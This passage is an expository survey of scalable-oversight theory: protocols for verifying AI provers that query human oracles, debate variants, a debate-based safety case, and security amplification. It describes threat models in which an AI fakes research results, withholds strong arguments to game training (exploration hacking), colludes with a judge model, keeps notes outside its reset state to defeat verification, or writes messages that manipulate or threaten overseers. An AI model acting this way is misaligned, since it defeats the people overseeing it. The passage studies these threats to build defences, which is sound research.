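Parity is as sensitive to errors as a computation can be, whereas Chen and colleagues consider computations that tolerate some errors. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A false answer can change later questions, but the definition counts only the false answers, not those changes. A majority vote with 700 yeses and 300 noes is robust because a prover would have to change about 200 of the 1,000 answers to overturn it.

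If human time is the only scarce resource, a simple protocol is enough. The prover sends all its answers. The verifier runs the computation with them, confirms that it gives the claimed output, and then asks the lawyer 30 of the questions, picked at random. Suppose the computation tolerates 10% wrong answers. If the claimed output is false, more than 10% of the prover's answers must be wrong, and the 30 checks find at least one wrong answer about 96% of the time.

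In this version, the verifier still has to read every answer and run the whole computation. Chen and colleagues also avoid this, by treating the list of questions and answers as the input to a proof of proximity, which lets a verifier detect that an input is far from having some property without reading all of it. If the claimed output is false and the computation is ε-robust, the true list is further than ε from every list that would lead to that output. The verifier can therefore detect the false claim, provided that the entries it reads are the true ones.

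Suppose a program first asks the lawyer whether each clause is unusual, and then asks a follow-up question about each unusual clause. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover sends a checksum, a summary of the questions and answers, for each of the two levels.
2. In a proof of proximity, the prover shows that the lists lead to the claimed output and match the checksums. At the end, the verifier names the positions it wants to see.
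3. The prover sends the questions and answers at those positions. The verifier puts each of these questions to the lawyer and rejects if any answer differs.
4. In a second proof of proximity, the prover shows that the follow-up questions it has just revealed really do follow from the first-level answers. The verifier again asks to see some entries and checks their answers with the lawyer.
5. The first-level questions depend only on the contract, so the prover can show with an ordinary interactive proof that they are the right ones.

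The checksums and the second proof of proximity are unnecessary if all the questions are fixed in advance. They are needed here because a proof of proximity guarantees only that some list close to the true one fits the claim, and there may be several such lists. Without the checksums, the prover could switch to whichever list suited the verifier's latest request. The prover commits to one list by sending the checksums first. They come from an error-correcting code chosen so that no two different lists close to the true one have the same checksum.

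Chen and colleagues' other two protocols rely on cryptography. In the table, ℓ is the number of questions asked in the computation, *D* the depth of its circuit, *d* the number of levels, *n* the length of the input, and 2^−σ the permitted probability of error. The figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, the length of the questions, and the resources the cryptography uses.

| Protocol | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's time | Rounds | Cheating provers |
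|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | σ/ε | σ(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | *D* | Any |
| Robust, with *d* levels | σ*d*/ε | σ*d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | *dD* | Any |
| Robust, with cryptography | 1/ε | 1/ε + *n* | Constant | Only those with limited computing power |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | 1 | *n* | log *n* | Only those with limited computing power |

In the first two rows, lowering ε shrinks the term εℓ*D* in the verifier's time but raises the number of questions to the lawyer. With a million questions, a depth of 100 and ε = 0.1, the verifier puts only around ten questions to the lawyer, but εℓ*D* is ten million. The simple protocol could well take less time than that. A computation that tolerates 10% wrong answers also tolerates 0.01%, so the verifier may run the protocol with the smaller value. This reduces the ten million to 10,000 but raises the number of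 questions to the lawyer from ten to 10,000, which would be a bad trade for oversight where a lawyer's time costs much more than a computer's.

Cryptography removes the trade-off. The prover uses a hash tree to condense its whole list into a short fingerprint, after which it can reveal single entries but can't change them. It also gives a short proof that the list behind the fingerprint leads to the claimed output. The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random, which is 20 for ε = 0.1, and checks them with the lawyer. If more than 10% of the entries are false, the 20 checks miss them all at most about 12% of the time, and the verifier can repeat the protocol to reduce that. But the guarantee fails if the prover can find two lists with the same fingerprint.

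### An oracle that needs one question

The last row of the table covers computations that need not be robust. The oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that can answer questions at every point of a finite field. The prover encodes its questions in a polynomial *G* and its answers in a polynomial *F*, so that *G*(1) is the first question and *F*(1) is its answer. After the prover has committed to both polynomials, the verifier picks a random number *u*, asks the oracle question *G*(*u*), and compares the reply with *F*(*u*).

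A single false answer makes *F* differ from the correct polynomial, and two different polynomials agree at no more points than their degree. If the degree is 10¹² and the field has 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance of missing the false answer is below 1 in 10²⁶. One question is therefore enough, even for the parity of a thousand answers.

However, *G*(*u*) is almost never a question from the original list. It is like asking the lawyer about clause (5, 3). Chen and colleagues suggest using a database as the oracle instead, since any database of zeros and ones has a polynomial extension. But the extension's value at a random point depends on nearly every entry, as in the example with four clauses, so somebody the verifier trusts has to compute it from the whole database. The verifier asks only one question, but answering it may take a very long time. They regard this protocol as a first step towards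 oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Human judgement might be closer to such an oracle than to a random one, but they have no protocol for it.

### Rewinding the prover

An overseer often controls the computer a model runs on, and can save the model's state and restore it later. Guan and colleagues use this ability to replace both the cryptography and the long proofs of proximity. They still assume the computation is robust, but only on the input in question.

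The honest prover computes a long encoded record of the computation, including the oracle's answers, but doesn't send it. Each time the verifier needs a symbol of the record, it restores the prover to its state when the record was complete and asks for that symbol. The prover can't remember earlier requests, so its reply to each possible request is already fixed, as if it had written the whole record down. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used a similar idea in debate, where one debater can question copies of its opponent that don't know what else has been asked.

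The protocol holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. The verifier asks the oracle on the order of 1/ε questions, and its running time grows roughly with 1/ε plus the length of the input and output, regardless of the circuit's size or depth. Before the first proof, the verifier must read the circuit once, which takes about as long as running it, but it can reuse this work for every later input. The honest prover's running time is proportional to the size of the circuit, unless ε is very small.

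All this depends on a complete reset. Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if a cheating prover can use storage outside the saved state. An AI agent that can write to a file or leave a message for another agent might keep notes on the verifier's questions. A client who reaches the model only through a company's website would also have to trust the company to reset the model properly.

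In a test of the protocol, the oracle was a program that recognises handwritten digits from six visible pixels and is correct 59.4% of the time. The computation took many random six-pixel views of one image, queried the oracle on whether each view showed a given digit, and output the majority answer. With about 67 million views, the verifier typically made about 80 oracle queries, for an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. The verifier took 1.9 milliseconds, compared with 16 milliseconds to run the computation directly. With fewer than about seven million views, the verifier was slower than running the computation directly. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation on the largest examples.

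The experiment shows that the protocol runs at this scale, but the task hardly needs a prover. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images on which the vote was already fairly one-sided, and about 31% of the answers would have had to change to overturn a typical result. By a standard bound, a verifier working alone could get the same error probability by polling about 145 random views, so the prover saves the verifier fewer than half its questions. A prover would be more useful for a robust computation whose output can't be estimated from a small sample, but Guan and colleagues have not tested one. In the digit experiment, they used only honest provers and looked up stored answers instead of running the oracle.

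A second experiment, on a computation without an oracle, compared rewinding with a fast cryptographic proof system. The prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast with rewinding, because it did not have to compute cryptographic commitments. Guan and colleagues also favour avoiding cryptography where possible because AI systems may find ways to attack the assumptions it relies on. They cite recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would make a widely used cryptographic problem easier to solve.

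### Checking a claim about confidential data

Sometimes the verifier has plenty of time but isn't allowed to see the evidence. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, an employer wants to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights. The answer depends on a doctor's judgement of medical records that the employer shouldn't see. In the second, a drug company wants to convince a partner that a new molecule passes certain tests without revealing its structure. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns from it only that the claim is true.

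Chiesa and his co-authors prove that no such method works for every computation with a random oracle, even if the prover and verifier can both run for much longer than the computation itself. Their argument is similar to a drug search with a trillion possible molecules and 40 tests, where each result is as random as a coin toss. The prover claims to know a molecule that passes all 40 tests. There is a good chance that no such molecule exists, and in that case a cheating prover can pick any molecule at random, pretend that it passed every test, and otherwise behave honestly. The verifier can discover this only by testing that molecule. A reliable verifier must therefore also test an honest prover's molecule, which it can't do without learning its structure.

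The result rules out even a weaker kind of privacy, in which the verifier may learn something about the molecule as long as it can't work out the whole structure. It also applies to debate. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the judge. If only the honest debater knows it, the judge and the opponent can still learn it in some cases, even when they follow the rules.

The oracle can solve this problem by signing its answers. The doctor attaches a digital signature to each question and answer, and the prover gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds correctly signed answers leading to the claimed conclusion. This works for every computation, robust or not, if standard cryptographic hash functions are secure. To change one of the thousand answers in the parity example, a prover would have to forge a signature. The verifier has to trust the doctor to sign only genuine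 answers and keep the signing key safe, and the doctor sees the questions.

Chiesa and colleagues also present signed answers as an alternative to debate for overseeing powerful AI systems. They overlook how much work this requires when the oracle is a person. In the earlier protocols, the prover can predict what the lawyer would say, and the lawyer has to answer only the verifier's few questions. But a prediction has no signature, so to prove a result that depends on 1,000 answers, the prover needs the lawyer to answer and sign all 1,000. That may be worthwhile if many people want to check the same result, or if a database or laboratory can sign its output automatically, but it doesn't help an overseer who has time for only 30 questions.

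### Certificates that anyone can check

In all the protocols for robust computations so far, the verifier chooses what to check after the prover has committed itself. A company might prefer to publish a single certificate that auditors could check later without interacting with the company. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, prove that this is impossible, even for robust computations, when the verifier is public and uses no randomness, asks far fewer questions than the computation does, and works with public settings much shorter than the input. The result holds for certificates of any length.

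The proof uses a very simple computation, which asks *Q* questions about an input and outputs the majority answer. Suppose *Q* is 1,000 and the verifier checks 50 answers. Without randomness, a cheating prover can work out which 50 the verifier will check. If the true answer is yes for those 50 and no for the other 950, the prover can write a certificate as though all 1,000 were yes. The verifier asks its 50 questions, gets 50 yeses and accepts, even though the computation is very robust because the true majority is overwhelmingly no. This can happen even if the oracle is fixed before the verifier's settings are chosen. When the settings are shorter than the input, there are more possible inputs than settings, so one fixed oracle can contain a misleading input for each setting, and the prover can search for the one it needs.

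The condition on randomness matters because the theorem doesn't rule out an auditor who makes random choices after seeing the certificate. If the certificate is the full list of 1,000 answers, for example, any auditor can pick 30 at random and check them with the lawyer. But each auditor then has to read the entire list and use some of the lawyer's time.

Goldwasser and Kalai offer two ways to keep the certificate short. In the first, the verifier holds a secret key that hides which answers it will check. It asks on the order of λ/ε questions, where λ measures the security required. With λ = 128 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,280 questions before constant factors. Only someone with the key can check the certificate, which gets longer as the computation uses more memory. In the second, the oracle signs its answers. Anyone can then check the certificate without questioning the oracle, and the computation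 doesn't have to be robust, but the prover again needs a signature for every answer. Both methods rely on the assumption that equations containing small random errors are hard to solve.

The prover can also update these certificates after each step of a long conversation, keeping a short proof of everything so far without going back over the earlier steps. In the version for robust computations, however, every intermediate claim has to be robust, not just the final one. A few false answers may leave a final majority unchanged but still alter an exact running count along the way.

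### Is human judgement robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and an output that depends on a single answer wouldn't mean much. This argument has some merit. If a lawyer wrongly objects to 1% of good clauses, and a contract passes only if he accepts all 1,000 of its clauses, practically every good contract will fail.

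But many safety decisions depend on a single serious fault. Chen and his co-authors introduce their subject with a contract in which every passage must be correct, but their robust protocols, like proofs of proximity, do not protect against a single bad clause. They suit questions such as whether most of a long report is accurate, where an overseer can tolerate some errors.

Chen and his co-authors suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well when mistakes are independent. If each lawyer is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of nine is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But a prover who chooses where to lie can exploit the redundancy. Suppose the parity computation asks nine lawyers each of its 1,000 questions. Even if the lawyers always agree, the prover can flip the result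 by changing five of the 9,000 answers, all on the same question, which is a smaller share than one in 1,000. To find one of the five with 95% probability, the verifier would have to check more than 4,000 answers, compared with 950 when each question has only one answer. Chen and his co-authors leave turning the intuition about redundancy into a precise model as an open problem.

Majority votes also don't remove mistakes that people share. If a cleverly worded clause fools 80% of lawyers, a panel of nine will get it wrong 98% of the time. The protocols can't detect this, because they define the correct output as the one that follows from the lawyers' actual answers. A robust computation tolerates some shared mistakes, but they reduce the number of false answers it can tolerate from the prover. If it tolerates 10% wrong answers and lawyers share mistakes on 5% of the questions, the prover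 could change the output by answering just over 5% of the other questions falsely. The verifier then needs 59 checks instead of 29 to find a false answer with 95% probability. If the shared mistakes exceed 10%, the output may be wrong even when the prover is honest, and more checks won't reveal it.

Finally, an honest prover has to predict the lawyer correctly, and the protocols reject at the first mismatch. An honest prover that is right about the lawyer 99% of the time would fail a test of 30 questions about a quarter of the time. The verifier in the simple protocol can fix this by asking 60 questions and allowing two mismatches. The honest prover passes this test about 98% of the time, and a prover with false answers to 10% of the questions fails it about 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues haven't tested their protocols, and they say an important next step is to find out which realistic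 oversight tasks are robust enough.

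## When the debaters' own computing power is limited

A verifier with a single prover struggles to find one false answer among a thousand. In a debate, the opponent can point to the false answer, but only if he can find it. The theorems about PSPACE assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so in that setting he always can.

A debater with limited computing power may know that a claim is false and still be unable to show where the argument for it goes wrong. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. A fast test shows Bob that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal any factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false. To find out which, he would have to make progress towards factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

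### Debaters who run in polynomial time

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that the debater who is right can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The table gives their main results without constant factors. *T* is the number of steps in the computation, *S* is the memory it uses, and ℓ is the length of a question to a person. *K* measures how sensitive the computation is to noise in people's answers.

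| Subject of the debate | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computation with limited memory | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | Constant |
| Any computation, with cross-examination | *T* log *T* | ℓ log *T* | Constant |
| A proposed solution, with cross-examination | *T* | ℓ log *T* | Constant |
| A computation with noisy answers, with cross-examination | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + ℓ log *T* | *K*² |

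For computations with limited memory, the debaters use the halving protocol. Alice can find the true midpoints by running the computation, which now has only polynomially many steps. With cross-examination, the judge checks the one disputed step by asking a person at most one question. When Alice proposes a solution, such as a research plan with an argument for it, the work counted in the theorem includes defending the solution but not finding it.

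People don't always give the same answer to the same question. To allow for this, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors treat each answer as random, with some fixed probability of "yes". Alice claims that a computation using such answers would output "yes" at least two-thirds of the time, and the debaters go through it step by step:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1. If the step is a question to a person, this is the probability that a person would say yes.
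2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so the result is random if either side is honest.
3. Alice writes 1 if the result is no larger than her stated probability, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that her probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many people. Alice loses if the share who say yes is too far from her number, and otherwise Bob loses.
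5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit decides the outcome.

In one of the paper's examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn and asks for an analysis of all the studies without clear flaws. Alice leaves out one study and says a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of raters about that study alone. The debater who is right wins with probability at least 3/5, and the judge can raise that probability by repeating the debate.

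Small errors in Alice's probabilities can add up, so the number of answers the judge needs depends on *K*. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final output must change by less than *K*δ. Suppose a contract passes only if people accept all 1,000 of its clauses. If the acceptance rate for each clause falls from 100% to 99.9%, the contract's chance of passing falls from 100% to 37%. *K* is about 1,000 for this contract. The number of answers grows with *K*², so settling a dispute about one clause takes about a million times as many answers as it would if *K* were 1. If the contract needs only a majority of its clauses to pass, and people accept each one 90% of the time, *K* is between two and three, however long the contract is.

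Even a constant number of questions can be very large. For *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A more careful proof would probably reduce this number, since the paper is mainly about how the number grows. But the protocol tests Alice's probability to within 1/600, which by itself takes hundreds of thousands of answers.

### Arguments too long to write out

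These theorems cover only computations that a person could have checked from start to finish by reading a transcript of polynomial length. The honest debater has to do at least the work of producing that transcript. Barnes and Christiano pointed out in *Debate update* (2020) that experts are often right to be confident in an answer they couldn't justify to a layperson in any reasonable time. An expert may rely on concepts and instincts that took years to acquire. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the doubly-efficient protocols, raises the same problem for a language model that has learned a quick method from its training data. A justification that people could follow might be as long as the data.

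Alice can write much less if she justifies only the step that Bob challenges, but Bob then has to choose that step before seeing its justification, and as in the debate about the prime number, he may not know which one is wrong. Suppose Alice is a model whose reasoning has 10,000 steps, and each takes 10,000 smaller steps to justify to a person. The full argument has 100 million steps, but Alice writes only 20,000, which are her own 10,000 and the 10,000 that justify the challenged step.

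### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem when people debated physics questions. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had failed at least one easy physics problem, so they couldn't work out the answers themselves. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could argue for the wrong answer to any of the questions they studied in such a way that neither debater could find the mistake. They call such arguments *obfuscated*.

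To build one, a debater repeatedly relies on claims that may or may not be true. Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. Alice wants to prove a false statement F. She picks unrelated statements A, B and C, each of which has a 50% chance of being true as far as anyone can tell. Write D for "if A, then F". Alice makes the four claims in the right-hand column, which together imply F. Exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on A, B and C:

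| A | B or C | The false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | If B, then A |
| False | B is false | If "if B, then A", then A |
| True | C is true | If C, then D |
| True | C is false | If "if C, then D", then D |

Each claim has a 25% chance of being the false one. Alice can split every claim again in the same way, and exactly one claim will still be false. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are about a million claims.

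A judge who checks 1,000 of the million claims at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the false one. Bob knows that F is false, but he can't locate the false claim any better than the judge can. An honest argument with a million true claims would look almost the same to the judge, who would find nothing wrong in the 1,000 he checked. If the judge accepts arguments in which nobody finds a flaw, Alice can convince him of falsehoods, but if he rejects them, an honest debater can't convince him of anything that takes a long argument.

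Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime number example would fool a judge in practice, because Bob could explain that factoring is known to be much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments were harder to expose, because a debater might feel from long experience that his opponent was approaching a problem in a needlessly messy way but be unable to convey this to the judge.

Researchers concluded that if debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only what the debaters could have proved by writing out the whole argument. Such claims make up the class MA, which is like NP except that the checker may toss coins. MA is probably much smaller than PSPACE. The doubly-efficient protocols reach this limit while using little of the judge's time.

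The 2024 post describes one attempt to get past the limit by letting Bob test whether Alice could know what she claims. He multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain the factors. If the copy claims to know and gets it wrong, Bob can prove that the answer is wrong. This works only if Bob can invent similar problems whose answers he knows. The post gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, where producing even one solved problem is hard. A copy of Alice could also say that it doesn't know, and nobody has found a precise rule for when that answer should count against Alice.

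### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits claims into subclaims and chooses which one to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities:

1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability gives a yes or a no, and Alice receives a small payment if it matches her answer.
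2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. A random draw picks one combination, and a fixed rule determines whether the current claim would then be true (1) or false (0).
4. Alice's payoff depends on the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too low", she gains when the result is higher and loses when it is lower. If she said "too high", it is the other way round.
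5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they repeat the process with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a person judges the current claim, and this judgement replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the debate about the prime number, Bob gives Alice's main claim a probability of zero. He says that exactly one of her ten statements is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. (For simplicity, suppose the ranges cover only the smaller factor.) These estimates are consistent, so Alice has no contradiction to point out. Bob's probability of "no factor here" is 90% for each range. Suppose Alice picks one and a person could now check it. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 of the stake nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 of it the other time, so her average gain is zero. After six rounds of splitting, Bob's probability would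 be 99.9999%, and her average gain would still be zero.

Bob needs only probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. To show that such probabilities exist, the paper starts with equal probabilities, looks for a test by which Alice could tell them apart from the true answers, adjusts them to pass that test, and repeats. The number of adjustments is limited, so Bob is not much larger than Alice. But nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training has to find one.

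### Stable arguments

Bob can also use such estimates against an honest argument. Suppose a true claim depends on ten subclaims, all of them true. Bob says the main claim is false because exactly one of the ten is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only ten percentage points on each subclaim. After six rounds of splitting, he is off by only one in a million on each subclaim, so Alice gains almost nothing from being right.

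The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest prover only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is misjudged with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most ε. For an argument with ten true subclaims, ρ is 10 if all of them are necessary and 2 if any majority is enough. In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. With 900 studies, 600 are favourable, and a critic has to overturn 150 to remove the majority. If he picks the 150 at random, each favourable study is misjudged with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is misjudged with certainty, so ρ is 4.

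The stakes grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so Bob can't gain by lying early and admitting the truth later. With ρ = 2 and two rounds of splitting, the stakes are 1/8 for the opening answer, then 1/4, 1/2 and 1. If Bob says that a true claim is certainly false, Alice misses out on the opening 1/8. If he then tells the truth about the subclaims, he contradicts himself and she gains 1/4. If he keeps his estimates consistent, stability means he must be off by at least 1/2 on some subclaim, and by at least 1/4 on one beneath it. Alice follows those errors to the last round, where the person's judgement earns her at least 1/4. In both cases, Bob loses at least twice what he gained by lying.

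With *d* levels of splitting, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average if she can answer every subclaim correctly. A suitable Bob can limit any Alice to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. When she has no stable argument, she loses on average even if she is right. The protocol therefore fails to confirm some true claims, but it doesn't reward false ones. Mathematical proofs are a problem because one wrong step can ruin a whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check them instead.

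The guarantee is demanding in practice. Suppose there are ten subclaims at each of six levels and ρ is 2. The theorem implies that Alice is right at least 95% of the time only if stable arguments that she can answer exist for all but about one question in 12,800. The bound on Bob's size is more than 10¹⁹ times the length of the question, before constant factors, although the whole tree has only a million end points. By this bound, the protocol would take less work than checking the entire tree only once the tree was about fifty levels deep. A trained Bob might need far less computation than the bound allows, but the proof doesn't show this.

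The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, while the corrected version from July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. New co-authors Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake.

### Objections and a first experiment

In response to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plain account of the protocol by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes admired the technical work but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. Her concern had always been how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated. She would prefer a protocol that accepts a long, fragile argument when the debaters would be able to find a flaw if one existed. Irving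 agreed, but Jacob Pfau, who works with him on debate, thought the result should change the minds of most people who knew about the problem, since it showed that obfuscation threatens only completeness.

Barnes's objection is convincing. Prover-estimator debate removes the reward for hiding a flaw, but it doesn't help an honest debater whose argument is fragile. How much this matters depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

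Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. Their method takes a majority vote over the pieces of evidence. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* objects that the method fails when the pieces aren't independent. For example, ten studies that rely on the same faulty data can all be wrong. The post's author says that no specialist has checked it. The corrected definition of stability covers every pattern of errors, including correlated ones, but it doesn't show how to find stable arguments.

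Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the example with ten ranges, she could pick the false statement, say that 90% was too high, and gain 0.9 of the stake. Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar models, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, the guarantee no longer holds.

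In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with a billion parameters to play both roles, using reading-comprehension questions about passages of several thousand words. Larger models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou report that the debaters didn't learn to argue truthfully, and instead exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say that small scale alone doesn't explain it. But results from such small models are weak evidence about more capable ones, and even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts rather than to win the game. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, and the experiment shows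 that it can fail even when the game has a good equilibrium in theory.

### A safety case that relies on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

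- Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
- In this setting, a few errors can't cause a disaster.

Prover-estimator debate supports the second claim. Buhl and colleagues imagine a computation that works through every possible argument and counterargument, with a person judging each end point. The computation is too large to run, but a theorem about debate can show that a well-trained agent gives nearly the same answers. The developers must then argue separately that those answers are true and that small changes to the computation wouldn't make them false. This step requires stability, and Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence of it blank.

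Debate also needs good human judgement. Judges' random mistakes should average out during training, but biases they share won't. In practice a model would imitate the human judges, so developers must also show that this model is accurate and isn't colluding with the agent. Even careful judges may miss an argument that changes a word's meaning between subclaims, because they see only the end points of the debate. Prover-estimator debate can't expose this trick, though cross-examination can.

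The first claim depends on exploration. An agent could keep a bad habit by avoiding the strategies that training would reward instead, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a model might never use a strong counterargument that it is able to make, and its training would appear to have finished. One proposed test is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's payoff falls a lot, Bob had not been playing his best. Buhl and her co-authors list several such ideas but say that nobody yet knows how to get reliable guarantees.

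The agent also has to work in a setting where training can correct its mistakes before they add up. If one wrong action could be catastrophic, a low average error rate isn't enough, and developers would need assurance that the agent won't behave well in training and then act differently later. Buhl and her co-authors don't think anyone can yet use this approach to make a strong case that an AI system is safe.

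## Restricting the human overseer to a small set of inputs

Debate and the single-prover protocols all assume that the people they consult answer in good faith. But a very capable AI system might write a message that turns an overseer against the scheme. An argument could convert him to another cause, as political manifestos have converted many people, or a threat could frighten him into obedience. More speculatively, a string of apparently meaningless characters might affect a reader as flashing lights affect some people with epilepsy. People have read only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so the fact that most known texts are harmless is weak evidence about the rest.

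Paul Christiano proposed a defence against such messages for use with amplification. He calls an overseer *corrigible* if the overseer cooperates with whoever is asking the questions, which includes being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. An *attack* is a sequence of messages that makes the overseer stop cooperating.

Extra copies of an overseer protect against random lapses but not against attacks, because an attack that works on one copy works on all of them. An argument that turns one copy into a saboteur will do the same to every other copy that sees it, and the first saboteur can pass it on to copies that haven't. Using more copies also makes it more likely that one of them will come across an attack. *Security amplification* is Christiano's term for the problem of combining corrigible people into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

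### Splitting questions into harmless pieces

Christiano's solution relies on the hope that harmful messages have to be fairly complex. Let *k*ₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and let *k*₀ be the complexity below which questions are too simple to split further. If *k*ₐ is greater than *k*₀, the group can split any question of complexity *k*ₐ or more until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack. No member then sees anything that could corrupt him, so an attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on an individual. Christiano would then build a group whose members are groups, and repeat this until the simplest attack is too complex for anyone to find.

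For this to work, members must be able to handle a message without reading it. In the contract case, an overseer might see the question "Does [1] limit what the client can claim?", where [1] stands for a clause he never reads. He could ask for the first sentence of [1], receive it as [2], and pass [2] to another copy with a simpler question. Only the copies at the bottom see any words of the contract, and each sees just one or two.

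The argument has five parts, and Christiano doesn't claim to have completed any of them:

- a procedure for splitting questions;
- a suitable measure of complexity;
- a reason to think that every question above *k*₀ splits into strictly simpler ones;
- a reason to think that every question below *k*₀ is safe;
- a reason to think that a group is corrigible if all its members are.

### A measure of complexity

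Christiano starts by imagining that somebody asks him to pick a question at random. He might type random characters, think of something in his own life, or divide all possible questions into categories and toss coins to choose among them. He rules out only strategies that are deliberately harmful. Half the time, he thinks of one random question and then picks one of the subquestions that would come up in answering it. If µ(*Q*) is the probability that he ends up with question *Q*, the complexity of *Q* is

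*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that he would pick once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that he would pick once in 10⁸ tries has a complexity of about 27 bits.

Suppose that answering any question involves *N* subquestions, and that *Q*′ is a subquestion of *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on. Christiano picks *Q*₁ and then *Q*′ with probability ½ × µ(*Q*₁) × 1/*N*. Adding up the parents gives

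µ(*Q*′) ≥ (µ(*Q*₁) + µ(*Q*₂) + …) / 2*N*.

*Q*′ is therefore simpler than a parent *Q* if *Q* accounts for less than 1/(2*N*) of the parents' total probability. Someone who sees only the subquestion must be unlikely to guess which question it came from. With *N* = 16 subquestions, the chance of guessing correctly must be below 1 in 32, so each subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about its parent (32 = 2⁵).

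For example, suppose the question "When did this event happen?" could come from 100 different questions about causes and consequences, each with a complexity of 40 bits. The formula puts the subquestion's complexity at no more than 38.4 bits, so splitting has made it slightly simpler. If it could come from only ten such questions, the upper limit is 41.7 bits, which doesn't show that the subquestion is simpler than its parents. A subquestion that names a particular contract and clause would have few possible parents, whereas "Does [1] contain the word 'loss'?" could come from questions about thousands of contracts.

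The measure also applies to a process that generates questions. If the process produces *Q* with probability η(*Q*), its complexity is the largest value of log(η(*Q*)/µ(*Q*)). A process that picks at random from 1,024 questions of 40 bits each has a complexity of 30 bits, because about 2³⁰ draws from µ are enough to produce one of them. This makes splitting easier, since real questions come from a range of possibilities and a subquestion reveals less about which one it was. A variant of the measure ignores very rare outputs.

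Christiano writes that this can't be the right definition and expects researchers to find a better one. He thinks a good method of splitting must ensure that any small set of subquestions could have come from a much larger set of questions.

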